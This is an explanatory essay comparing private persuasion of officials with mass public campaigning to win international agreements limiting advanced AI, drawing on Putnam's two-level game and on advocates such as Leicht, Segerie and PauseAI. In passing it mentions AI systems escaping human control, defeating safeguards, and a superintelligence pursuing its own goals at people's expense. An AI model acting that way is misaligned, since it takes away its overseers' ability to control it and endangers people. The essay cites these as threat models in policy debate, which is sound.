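# Elite persuasion and mass mobilisation in campaigns for international AI agreements

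## What advocates are choosing between

Researchers, non-profit organisations and activists are campaigning for international agreements that would commit governments to common limits on the most capable AI systems. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and some want governments to ban its development. Others ask for narrower rules, for example on weapons that attack without a human decision. Either way, campaigners need more than one government to agree, since a company in one country has little reason to stop while its rivals abroad carry on. They most need the United States and China, where the leading developers work.

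Advocates disagree about whom to persuade. Some try to persuade the officials, scientists and security professionals who advise on policy, working in private. Others try to build enough public support to make inaction politically risky, and some groups try both. People who brief ministers fear that street protests will make AI a partisan issue, while protesters fear that insiders will make AI companies look respectable.

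### What campaigners want, and who can grant it

A binding treaty is the most demanding request. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that in November 2026 about 150 people in San Francisco, and others in some twenty cities, called on Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, had published a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No president can grant a treaty alone, because negotiators have to agree on a text and each country then has to ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it.

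An executive agreement is an international commitment that a US president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. Because only the president has to approve it on the American side, it is far quicker to get than a treaty, but a later president can usually drop it just as quickly.

A shared red line is a joint declaration by governments that none of them will do or allow a particular thing. Leaders can agree to one in a single meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Smaller powers can set red lines too. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument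 that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. This would not require consent from Washington or Beijing, but it would require a good deal of agreement among the countries themselves.

The most modest request is an incident channel, an agreed line for officials to warn or question their counterparts about an AI accident or attack. Heads of government can order one and civil servants can run it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. Two months later, they had not yet settled the details.

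These requests differ greatly in how many people can block them. A channel needs the agreement of a few dozen officials at most, while a treaty needs agreement between two governments, a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and whatever approval Beijing requires.

### Quiet persuasion, public pressure and the range between them

Quiet persuasion, which campaigners also call the inside game, uses private briefings, memos and expert meetings to influence people who make or advise on policy. It targets elite opinion, meaning the views of officials, legislators, senior scientists, security professionals and company leaders. It can succeed by changing what those people believe or by giving them a policy measure they can use.

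Public pressure, or the outside game, uses protests, media campaigns, petitions and electoral organising to make inaction politically damaging. It works through mass opinion, the views of the general public, but those views affect votes only if the issue has salience, which is how much attention people pay to it and how much it affects their vote. If 70 per cent of a country tells pollsters that it wants limits on AI, but none of those people would switch parties over it, mass opinion favours limits but the issue has almost no salience, and a politician can safely ignore the poll.

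Most tactics fall between two extremes. At one end, a researcher writes an unpublished memo for a single ministerial adviser. A group that briefs a hundred legislators one by one is still working in private, but the number it persuades now matters. A public letter signed only by scientists sits near the middle. Anyone can read it and newspapers may lead with it, but it relies on the signatories' standing as experts and asks nothing of the reader. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lies further along. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, organisations that can ask their members to write to a representative or attend a meeting. Marches are at the far end. One person can work at both ends within a year. Nate Soares heads MIRI, which published the draft treaty in May,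 and he joined a demonstration in Washington in November.

AI safety advocacy began mostly in private. Before 2023 most people had never heard the argument that AI might escape human control, and many who had took it for science fiction, so a campaign had few listeners outside a small circle of researchers. Those researchers had technical knowledge that laboratories and governments wanted, and many took jobs there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with real gains, including a transparency regime in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, a British government institute that tests AI models, and safety-testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the public something to have an opinion about, and in 2023 prominent scientists signed public warnings. Some advocates concluded that ordinary people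 would now listen. Some also distrusted working from the inside. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Events since have strengthened their case. Trump rescinded Biden's order, the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act, and in August 2025 a network of political funds launched with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

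### The two-level game

A government that signs an agreement has to satisfy both the other side and its own country. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), where he called it a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative deal. At Level II, the people each negotiator answers to decide whether to accept it. A country's win-set is the set of all Level I deals that would gain the necessary majority at Level II in a yes-or-no vote. The vote can't allow amendments because both countries must accept the same text, so a change by either one reopens the talks. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

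Putnam uses "ratification" loosely, to include both a Senate vote and unions' cooperation with an austerity programme. In this sense, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. A country without competitive elections therefore also has a win-set, though fewer people determine it and they are harder for an outsider to reach.

The size of a win-set depends partly on how bad people think it would be to have no agreement. Those who expect to lose little without a deal will accept fewer deals, so a campaign that convinces voters that an unrestrained AI race endangers them should widen the range they accept. But publicity can also narrow that range, because politicisation often brings in groups who worry less about having no agreement. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, and gives it as one reason why diplomats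 value secrecy.

The negotiator also has views and, in effect, a veto. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty after the First World War. Perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratifying it with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

The 1978 Bonn summit, the case that prompted the theory, went better. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and both did so. Putnam found that in each government a minority of officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not win the argument at home without that demand. He concedes that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit. If he is right, an adviser who has lost an internal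 argument is still worth persuading, because a foreign offer can later turn that adviser's minority view into policy.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two countries, A and B, are negotiating a limit on AI development, measured on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). The numbers are invented.

In Country B, the leader and the voters both accept any limit from 3 to 8. In Country A, the voters accept 1 to 4, but the president, who negotiates in person, accepts only 1 to 2. "Voters" here means everyone whose consent the government needs at home, including legislators. Voters in both countries would accept a limit between 3 and 4, but there is no deal because Country A's president will not go above 2. The table shows what happens as Country A changes while Country B stays the same.

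| What happens in Country A | Voters accept | President accepts | Limits both countries can agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | none |
| Advisers convince the president | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Voters change their minds, but few would vote on the issue | 1 to 7 | 1 to 2 | none |
| Voters change their minds and many would vote on the issue | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Advisers convince the president and voters change their minds | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
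| Advisers convince the president, but a backlash hardens voters | 1 to 2 | 1 to 6 | none |

Persuading the president makes a deal possible at once, but voters cap it at 4, even if advisers convince the president that 9 is the right number. Persuading voters lifts the cap, but unless the issue is also salient to them, it produces no deal, because the president can keep refusing without political consequences.

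Salience connects the two columns. In the fourth row the president still privately prefers 2, but refusing a popular deal now threatens the next election, so the president gives way as far as 5. In Putnam's account of the same mechanism, the other side gains considerable leverage if everyone at the table knows that rejecting a deal the country would ratify endangers the negotiator's own position. He thinks discontent at home over the Vietnam War affected the US agreement in Paris in this way.

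Suppose instead that Country A had started with a president who accepts up to 6 and voters who stop at 2. More briefings would then achieve nothing, and only a change among voters could open a deal. An advocate therefore needs to know whether the leader's range or the voters' range is narrower in a given country at a given time. One strong hint about the United States in late 2026 comes from Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which reports that Trump, speaking at the November summit, opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and said that his government would not allow it. If he meant it, his position rules out a treaty, whatever the voters think.

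Real negotiations are more complicated than this example because they cover many issues at once, and a negotiator can trade a concession on one for a gain on another. Nobody publishes the ranges, either. According to Putnam, even the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, and advocates who aren't part of the negotiations will probably do worse.

### Five stages at which a campaign can succeed

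An agreement can fail at several points, and different people decide at each, so it is more useful to assess a campaign at five separate stages than to ask only whether it worked.

1. Getting on the agenda. Leaders begin to treat the matter as one for governments to settle together. At the United Nations in September 2026 several world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by welcoming the calls and asking for practical solutions.

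2. Opening talks. Governments agree on a forum and give negotiators a mandate. At a New York event that same month, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons at a review conference in November, as the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Calling for talks is still agenda work. The second stage begins when a mandate exists.

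3. Shaping the text. Small differences in wording decide what an agreement forbids. Bessent, describing what Trump and Xi had agreed, spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of no autonomy for "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under one phrase and outside the other.

4. Winning ratification. Each country consents, in Putnam's wide sense. An executive agreement or a red line avoids the Senate, but the armed forces, agencies and companies that have to comply can still drag their feet.

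5. Keeping the agreement in force. A government may break its word because cheating pays, or a new leader may simply withdraw. Success here means that the agreement survives a change of government, and that takes years to observe.

These stages are the basis for judging evidence in the later sections. A march that fills the news for a week may have put an issue on the agenda without changing the text of any agreement, and a well-placed memo may have secured a clause in an agreement that the next president abandons. Campaigns do not always take the stages in order. MIRI, for example, wrote its draft treaty before any government had agreed to negotiate one.

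## The case for quiet persuasion of officials, scientists and security establishments

People who favour quiet persuasion generally accept that the public worries about AI, but they doubt that anyone can organise that worry into pressure for the right policy. They also fear that trying would damage the private channels that already work. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued this at length in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. At the time, PauseAI's protests were drawing headlines in Britain, and MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish a book warning the general public of extinction from AI.

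### Why Leicht thinks a movement would go wrong

Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a loose idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by whether it wins the demand. If the leaders change the demand, members feel betrayed and start fighting each other.

Demands in AI policy need to change often because the technical facts behind them keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies spend on training a model rather than running it. Leicht thinks a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, would have been unworkable by 2025. Unlike a mass membership, a small group of specialists can drop such a demand quickly. He compares a mass movement on AI to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind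 one policy but, he says, could not then carry them to another issue.

Brexit is a doubtful example, since Nigel Farage's Reform UK has gathered many of the same voters around immigration. But a party that keeps adding grievances is not much like a movement that can replace one technical threshold with another. Specialists also have trouble changing thresholds once they are set. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that face extra duties, although the European Commission can adjust the number. Rival governments would find it much harder to agree on a treaty that gave one body this power.

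Campaigners also need to know whether they are succeeding. Road safety groups can count deaths, so their supporters can see why they move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. There is no similar count for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some apparent victories may increase that risk. If pressure leads a company to withhold a powerful model from customers, the company may still use it internally, where outsiders know less about it.

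Leicht expects more popular causes to take over a movement in this position, especially as the 2028 presidential election approaches. Few people will march over loss of control alone, so organisers have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, and those worries are easier to explain. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a law that visibly regulates AI but does nothing about the dangers its founders cared about.

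Leicht's most unusual claim is that organised support can destroy the value of spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced popular opposition to it, and senators believed that opposition was real. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about the much wider public mood they seem to represent. The anger would have been much weaker evidence of that mood if the moratorium's supporters could have shown that a foundation had paid organisers to produce it. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety groups get their money. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, and he thinks this did no harm only because Bannon's effort was so much larger.

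The vote is awkward for an opponent of public campaigning, because it was one of the few recent victories he could name and public opposition was central to it. His answer, which he developed in later essays, is that blocking a law is easier than writing one. People who agree on nothing else can all oppose a law, but to write a law or a treaty they have to agree on what it should contain.

The last harm is to the experts who brief officials. Few outsiders know the field, so Leicht expects them to judge it by a movement's worst moments. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, as research shows, but only when the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

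### A test case, and what Leicht would build instead

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, treated it as the kind of policy a broad anti-AI coalition produces. A pause that covers only the United States would send chips, money and talent abroad, and even one country that refused to join a wider pause could host them. A pause therefore needs an enforceable treaty, which would take years to negotiate. Congress could pass a moratorium much sooner, and politicians facing an election would take that victory and promise to settle the rest later. Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause, because AI development would restart beyond the reach of democratic governments.

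The evidence so far is mixed. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* agrees that safety concerns are "a very junior partner" in the coalition and notes that the bill leaves out how to reach a treaty. Leicht also warned that the larger groups might trade away details such as an export ban, but the bill did contain one. According to Sanders's summary, which a reader quoted under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the bill would ban exports of advanced American chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI. Since the bill has almost no chance of passing, nobody has had to trade anything away, and the main prediction is untested.

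Leicht wants a variety of narrow organisations rather than a movement. Each would speak for a particular group on a particular issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation on child sexual abuse material. Others might speak for workers or for artists worried about copyright. Such groups look less manufactured because their members have an obvious stake. They can win on their own issue without following every change in safety research, and when one blunders, officials are less likely to blame the safety organisations.

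Support from youth and copyright groups helps more with domestic law than with agreements between governments. A legislature can pass a law on abuse material without China's agreement, but Leicht doesn't explain how these groups would help bring about a treaty. For that he relies on officials and experts. His *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) lists treaties among the policies that advocates should keep out of public attention, because they need precision and a nearly right version can do harm. He expects progress on safety cooperation to come from high-level meetings that few people notice.

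### How insiders work

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has worked both in private and in public, as co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and initiator of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he says that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible, mainly memos and letters that each go to one policymaker.

His case rests on how few people make the decisions. In France, he says, the president's office, the prime minister's office and a handful of ministries decide what the national AI safety institute does and what France puts on the agenda of the G7, the group of rich democracies. He would rather talk to the two or three officials who matter than try to persuade the whole parliament. Britain is different, because ministers come out of parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. That helps explain why the campaign group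 ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers.

International decisions involve even fewer people than national ones. There is no world parliament to lobby, and the bodies that matter for AI, such as the G7, the UN Security Council and the EU's AI Office, are mostly meetings or agencies of executive officials. These officials' decisions also affect systems that laws miss, such as military AI and models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act does not cover.

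Segerie distinguishes ways of behaving in a meeting with officials. In the "bazooka" approach, an advocate delivers a prepared briefing on extinction regardless of what the official is working on. That suits a parliament, where an advocate who alienates one member can try hundreds of others. In a ministry where three or four connected people matter, one bad meeting may permanently end the advocate's access.

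An advocate acting as a "useful assistant" finds out what an official needs this month and supplies it, even on a subject that matters little to the advocate. The help might be a short note, an introduction, or news that another government has endorsed some wording, which the official can then safely repeat. Weeks or months later, the official calls the advocate with a question about dangerous AI. The advocate is now a trusted adviser and can say what he believes. Segerie adds that an adviser who never does so has become a flatterer.

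His examples are small and specific. The G7's Hiroshima process sends AI companies a questionnaire and publishes their answers, and CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable. A UNESCO working group's draft report on red lines covered forbidden uses of AI but largely left out dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as escaping human control. CeSIA wrote a section on such behaviour, and the group accepted it. Both examples belong to the third stage of a campaign, shaping a text, although neither text binds a government.

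Much larger claims for quiet persuasion are hard to check. Segerie lists outcomes that somebody must have influenced in private, including Rishi Sunak's interest in AI risk when he was British prime minister, but he says that CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of those discussions and that he often doesn't know who took part. He also grants that outside pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could push. Secrecy makes good work hard to credit and bad work even harder to correct, because outsiders can't criticise a memo they never see. If an inexperienced group gives poor advice to one of the three officials who matter, other groups may lose access without learning why.

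Segerie does not think a few conversations in Paris would be enough. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another 2026 essay, he estimates that the beliefs of between 100 and 1,000 people will decide the matter. At least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums fall below the lowest level of his awareness scale. He counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. A small organisation could still hope to reach a few hundred people.

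### What political science adds

Political scientists also have reasons to think that attention can hurt a proposal. In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Slow Boring, 2021), Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued that the US Congress passes many laws with votes from both parties because few people are watching. Their examples include a $35 billion investment in clean energy research and a cut in hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Republicans could vote for both because nobody was calling them climate bills.

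A well-known bill that passes makes the president look successful, so members of the other party hurt their own electoral prospects by helping. An obscure bill doesn't count as anyone's victory. Yglesias and Bazelon drew partly on the political scientist Frances Lee. Her *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on others, even after controlling for subject. She attributes this to the president's role as the most visible leader of a party.

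Lee's finding is a problem for a loudly championed AI treaty, because winning two-thirds of the Senate normally takes votes from both parties. The president has to be involved in any treaty, but advocates can try to keep it from becoming the president's signature cause.

Quiet politics has worked at least once for hydrofluorocarbons, the gases on Yglesias and Bazelon's list. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase them down, by 69 votes to 27. Few voters had heard of it, but American chemical manufacturers had developed substitutes and wanted the agreement, so the vote shows how quiet politics can work with industry's help. The theory's other examples are mostly spending and regulatory laws. Yglesias and Bazelon chose them to illustrate the idea, so the examples can't show how often quiet proposals fail.

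Foreign policymakers respond more to some groups than to others. A 2005 study by Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page used three decades of surveys to compare the foreign policy preferences of US policymakers with those of business leaders, experts, labour leaders and the general public. It found that business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts. Labour had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence, except under particular conditions.

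Jacobs and Page's findings appear to support briefing experts before organising marches, but the two warned that business may influence the experts too. They also measured what policymakers said they wanted, which may differ from the agreements those policymakers later signed. On AI, the business leaders with the most at stake run the companies that an agreement would restrain.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While voters paid little attention, the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, because they could lobby well and because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise. When voters began to care, politicians had a reason to defy the managers. Low attention helps whoever has better private access. An AI safety group that keeps an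 issue quiet may protect it from party conflict but also make it easier for AI companies to get the rules they want.

### Where the case is weakest

The most obvious weakness of quiet persuasion is that access can vanish at an election, which Segerie calls one of the strongest objections to his approach. Officials leave with their ministers, and an organisation that relied on a few of them has to start again. Parliaments and public opinion change more slowly, so influence over them lasts longer. Trump's cancellation of Biden's executive order shows how much one change of government can undo. A hostile government can also stop work in other countries. Segerie says that much of CeSIA's strategy has to wait if the United States refuses to engage until 2028. He responds that anyone who can gain access to the White House should make that a priority.

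Banks got the White House's attention in 2026 with little help from advocates. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht, covers the American reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. According to Leicht, banks frightened of cyberattacks contacted the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became deeply involved. Leicht takes the episode as evidence that awareness among senior officials is enough for good safety policy, without a popular movement. He admits that chance largely determined who was in the room. He also thinks the resulting rules fit cyberattacks far better than biological weapons. Giving defenders early access to a hacking model lets them repair their software, but no one can use a few months' notice to vaccinate a population against a disease that doesn't yet exist. Officials can therefore respond quickly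 to one threat without preparing for others.

Insiders also tend to stay within the Overton window, the range of opinion that mainstream politics already accepts. Segerie mainly measures success by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly adopt language they already found acceptable, so a high score may show that advocates have adapted to prevailing opinion. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and that policy groups worry about respectability when they should be informing people. Segerie takes the criticism seriously but replies that campaigners who demand a moratorium may overlook modest requests that could pass now, such as mandatory incident reporting. Adding another imperfect safeguard helps a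 great deal if the safeguards fail for different reasons. But a sufficiently capable AI might defeat them all in the same way, and Segerie concedes that the case for adding more would then collapse.

Leicht argues that the fight over AI regulation is unlike the one over tobacco, in which poorly funded charities faced a rich industry. He thinks the pro-regulation side has substantial funding, good ideas and well-connected people in Washington, though he grants that industry has more money. He also thinks companies have a reason to compromise early, because if they block every moderate rule, advocates will turn to populists, who may write much harsher ones. That argument makes the quiet strategy depend heavily on public anger, because companies will fear harsher rules only if they believe voters might one day demand them.

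AI is becoming harder to keep out of public debate. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), it is gaining salience faster than any other issue. Leicht advises using political spending to persuade politicians to campaign on something else for now, and preparing sensible proposals for issues, such as jobs, that will get attention anyway. Mass mobilisation may be less certain than he fears. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested political messages about AI's economic effects across countries, and found that they changed people's policy preferences but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for extreme petitions. The messages concerned jobs and automation, so warnings of extinction might work differently.

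Delaying public debate also raises a democratic objection, which Leicht says keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives can try to work out a solution during their term, and voters can then judge the result. That is reasonable for a law that the next Congress can amend, but less reassuring for an agreement with a rival power, which is meant to outlast the government that signs it. Voters who never heard the argument for such an agreement may have little reason to defend it.

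Segerie now partly agrees with his critics about public opinion. An early draft of his essay said that the general public has no power, but he withdrew the claim. He now thinks public concern is the main reason why some countries' AI debates centre on protecting children. He also points to the 2026 US midterm campaigns, where local opposition to data centres could undo the work of a $200 million political fund. His own organisation, CeSIA, uses public opinion too. It commissioned a poll that found nine French people in favour of AI red lines for every one against, across party lines, and he shows it to political advisers as proof that they can support the idea without risk. He thinks CeSIA's most effective public work per hour in late 2025 was the day it spent arranging for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to appear on France's most-followed YouTube news channel, where the interview drew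 more than 600,000 views.

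## The case for building broad public pressure

Supporters of public pressure accept that officials and experts matter, but they doubt that a persuaded official will act while voters stay silent. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, took part in a conference that the campaign group PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, reports that she agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Fournes runs PauseAI, a federation of mostly volunteer groups in more than 15 countries. It is separate from PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded.

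Da Rui and Fournes build their case on an imaginary politician who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and more or less believes it. Acting on it would mean fighting an industry whose investment her government wants. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she assumes they would write about this if it mattered. So she does nothing, and a better briefing would not change that.

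### The argument in four steps

Campaigners word it differently, but the argument usually goes like this:

1. Experts alone cannot match the AI industry's money and access.
2. Politicians act on what voters will reward or punish.
3. Most people already want governments to regulate AI.
4. The missing ingredients are therefore salience and an organisation that can direct it at particular politicians.

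The claims about industry, politicians and public opinion are empirical. The conclusion also assumes that organisers can make the public care more about the issue and direct that concern towards the right policy, and there is much less evidence for that.

Industry had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. Civil society had 12 and academics had one. Campaigners also point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to produce safety plans and undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing. Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The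 AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety will never have as much power as the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups of voters who can lend it theirs.

This evidence does not show that experts always lose. The meeting count shows only who got meetings, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Da Rui and Fournes use the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, even a clumsy letter counts, because its author took the trouble to write it and will probably remember the issue at the next election. The briefers can supply the argument. Fournes used to work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money keeps his clients only if everyone else loses money too. He thinks politicians avoid unusual positions on AI for the same reason, and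 that a visible crowd of supporters makes such a position safer. Elmore adds that marchers can establish what a law should achieve and leave its wording to specialists.

Research on whether broad public pressure works is mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, cites a tally of nearly 300 American interest groups that researchers credit with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. But a tally of successes gives no failure rate, and the best-known American study is discouraging. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared policy with public preferences on 1,779 questions and found that average voters and mass-membership groups had little or no independent influence after accounting for wealthy citizens and business groups. Campaigners can reply that few of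 those questions ever decided an election, so the study may describe the low-attention politics they want to escape, though it gives no evidence that they can.

Bricmont's remark is also weak evidence, because a politician who tells campaigners to come back with more public support may just be declining politely.

### What people tell pollsters

The claim that most people want regulation has the best support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,029 in the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was well above the midpoint in all seven countries, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

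People can agree with a general statement without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical plans. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies ran them, and whether the rules were national or international. Safety-first plans beat innovation-first plans by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two features.

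The result on international rules should worry treaty campaigners. People in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international to national rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A movement could therefore win over every American who wants regulation and still have to persuade many of them that the rules should be international. Persuading people may be easier for weapons, since respondents across the seven countries preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for workplaces or policing.

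Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a national survey of 2,774 adults, finds overwhelming support in Britain for more active regulation. Diffusion also says that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. If that is right, it matters more to ministers than how many people support regulation.

Polls on the risk of extinction from AI seem to contradict one another. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the statement, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70 per cent did, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

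Concern about extinction looks much weaker when people have to rank their worries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Transformer reports that extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. AI as a whole also ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem.

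These results are compatible. Most people will agree when polled that governments should try to prevent human extinction, but the issue is not very salient to them.

### Whether wide support can become deep

Critics conclude that support for AI regulation is too shallow to use. Work published in 2025 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, gave this view some support. In the lab's report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) complained that most advocacy had been "insider-focused", slow and cut off from public energy. The lab's June article for Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, lists what a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. The lab found nearly all of these in short supply for AI. Many people were enjoying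 their chatbots, and no single disaster had brought scattered complaints together.

Public opinion of AI has worsened since then. In an NBC News poll that Transformer reported in April 2026, American voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, though this dislike is still far from organised pressure.

Da Rui and Fournes answer that movements normally start with shallow support. They rely on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. The main difference between those who went and those who withdrew was whether they knew other participants and had organised before. PauseAI therefore concentrates on training organisers who go on to train others, and recruits through friends rather than advertising.

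McAdam's finding suggests that strengthening people's convictions may be the wrong way to get them to act. But his applicants had already volunteered for something dangerous, so they were far more committed than someone who tells YouGov that AI worries them. Nobody has yet shown that PauseAI's method works for AI on a large scale. The group had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest march had drawn about 300 people. Its leaders put much of their hope in a sudden event that brings in far more people than the movement's regular members. They want an organisation in place beforehand because they doubt anyone could build one in time afterwards.

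They also concede that governments reached some earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong political constituency. They say AI is different because companies and states have much stronger reasons to keep developing it. That is plausible, but it also means the movement would have to be larger than a cloning ban would have needed.

### A demand people can repeat

A movement needs something to ask for, and PauseAI asks for a binding treaty that halts development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes want inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. They describe the pause as an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They also say a movement can't rally behind a hedged set of options, which is close to Leicht's complaint that movements cannot change their demands.

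Elmore defended the slogan "Pause AI" in 2023 by comparing it with the alternatives. "Align AI" takes a long explanation, and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that the industry would like. "Pause AI" is hard to misunderstand, and it puts the burden on companies to prove their systems are safe before they continue. Her nightmare was that Trump would adopt the phrase and everyone who disliked him would immediately reject it. She thought AI would become a party issue whether or not campaigners got involved, and that a varied coalition was the best protection. PauseAI also protects itself with a charter that binds its national groups and a licence to use its name that the central team can withdraw. These give it some control over its own chapters, but not over politicians who adopt the slogan.

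The Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to public campaigning late, in what Transformer describes as a begrudging change after decades in which leading figures in the field treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably give a system the goals they intend. In their view, a superintelligence would pursue whatever odd goals it ended up with, and people would die because they were in the way or because it could use the resources they depend on. The book ends by calling for an international ban, with observers from several countries monitoring the computing power needed for advanced AI.

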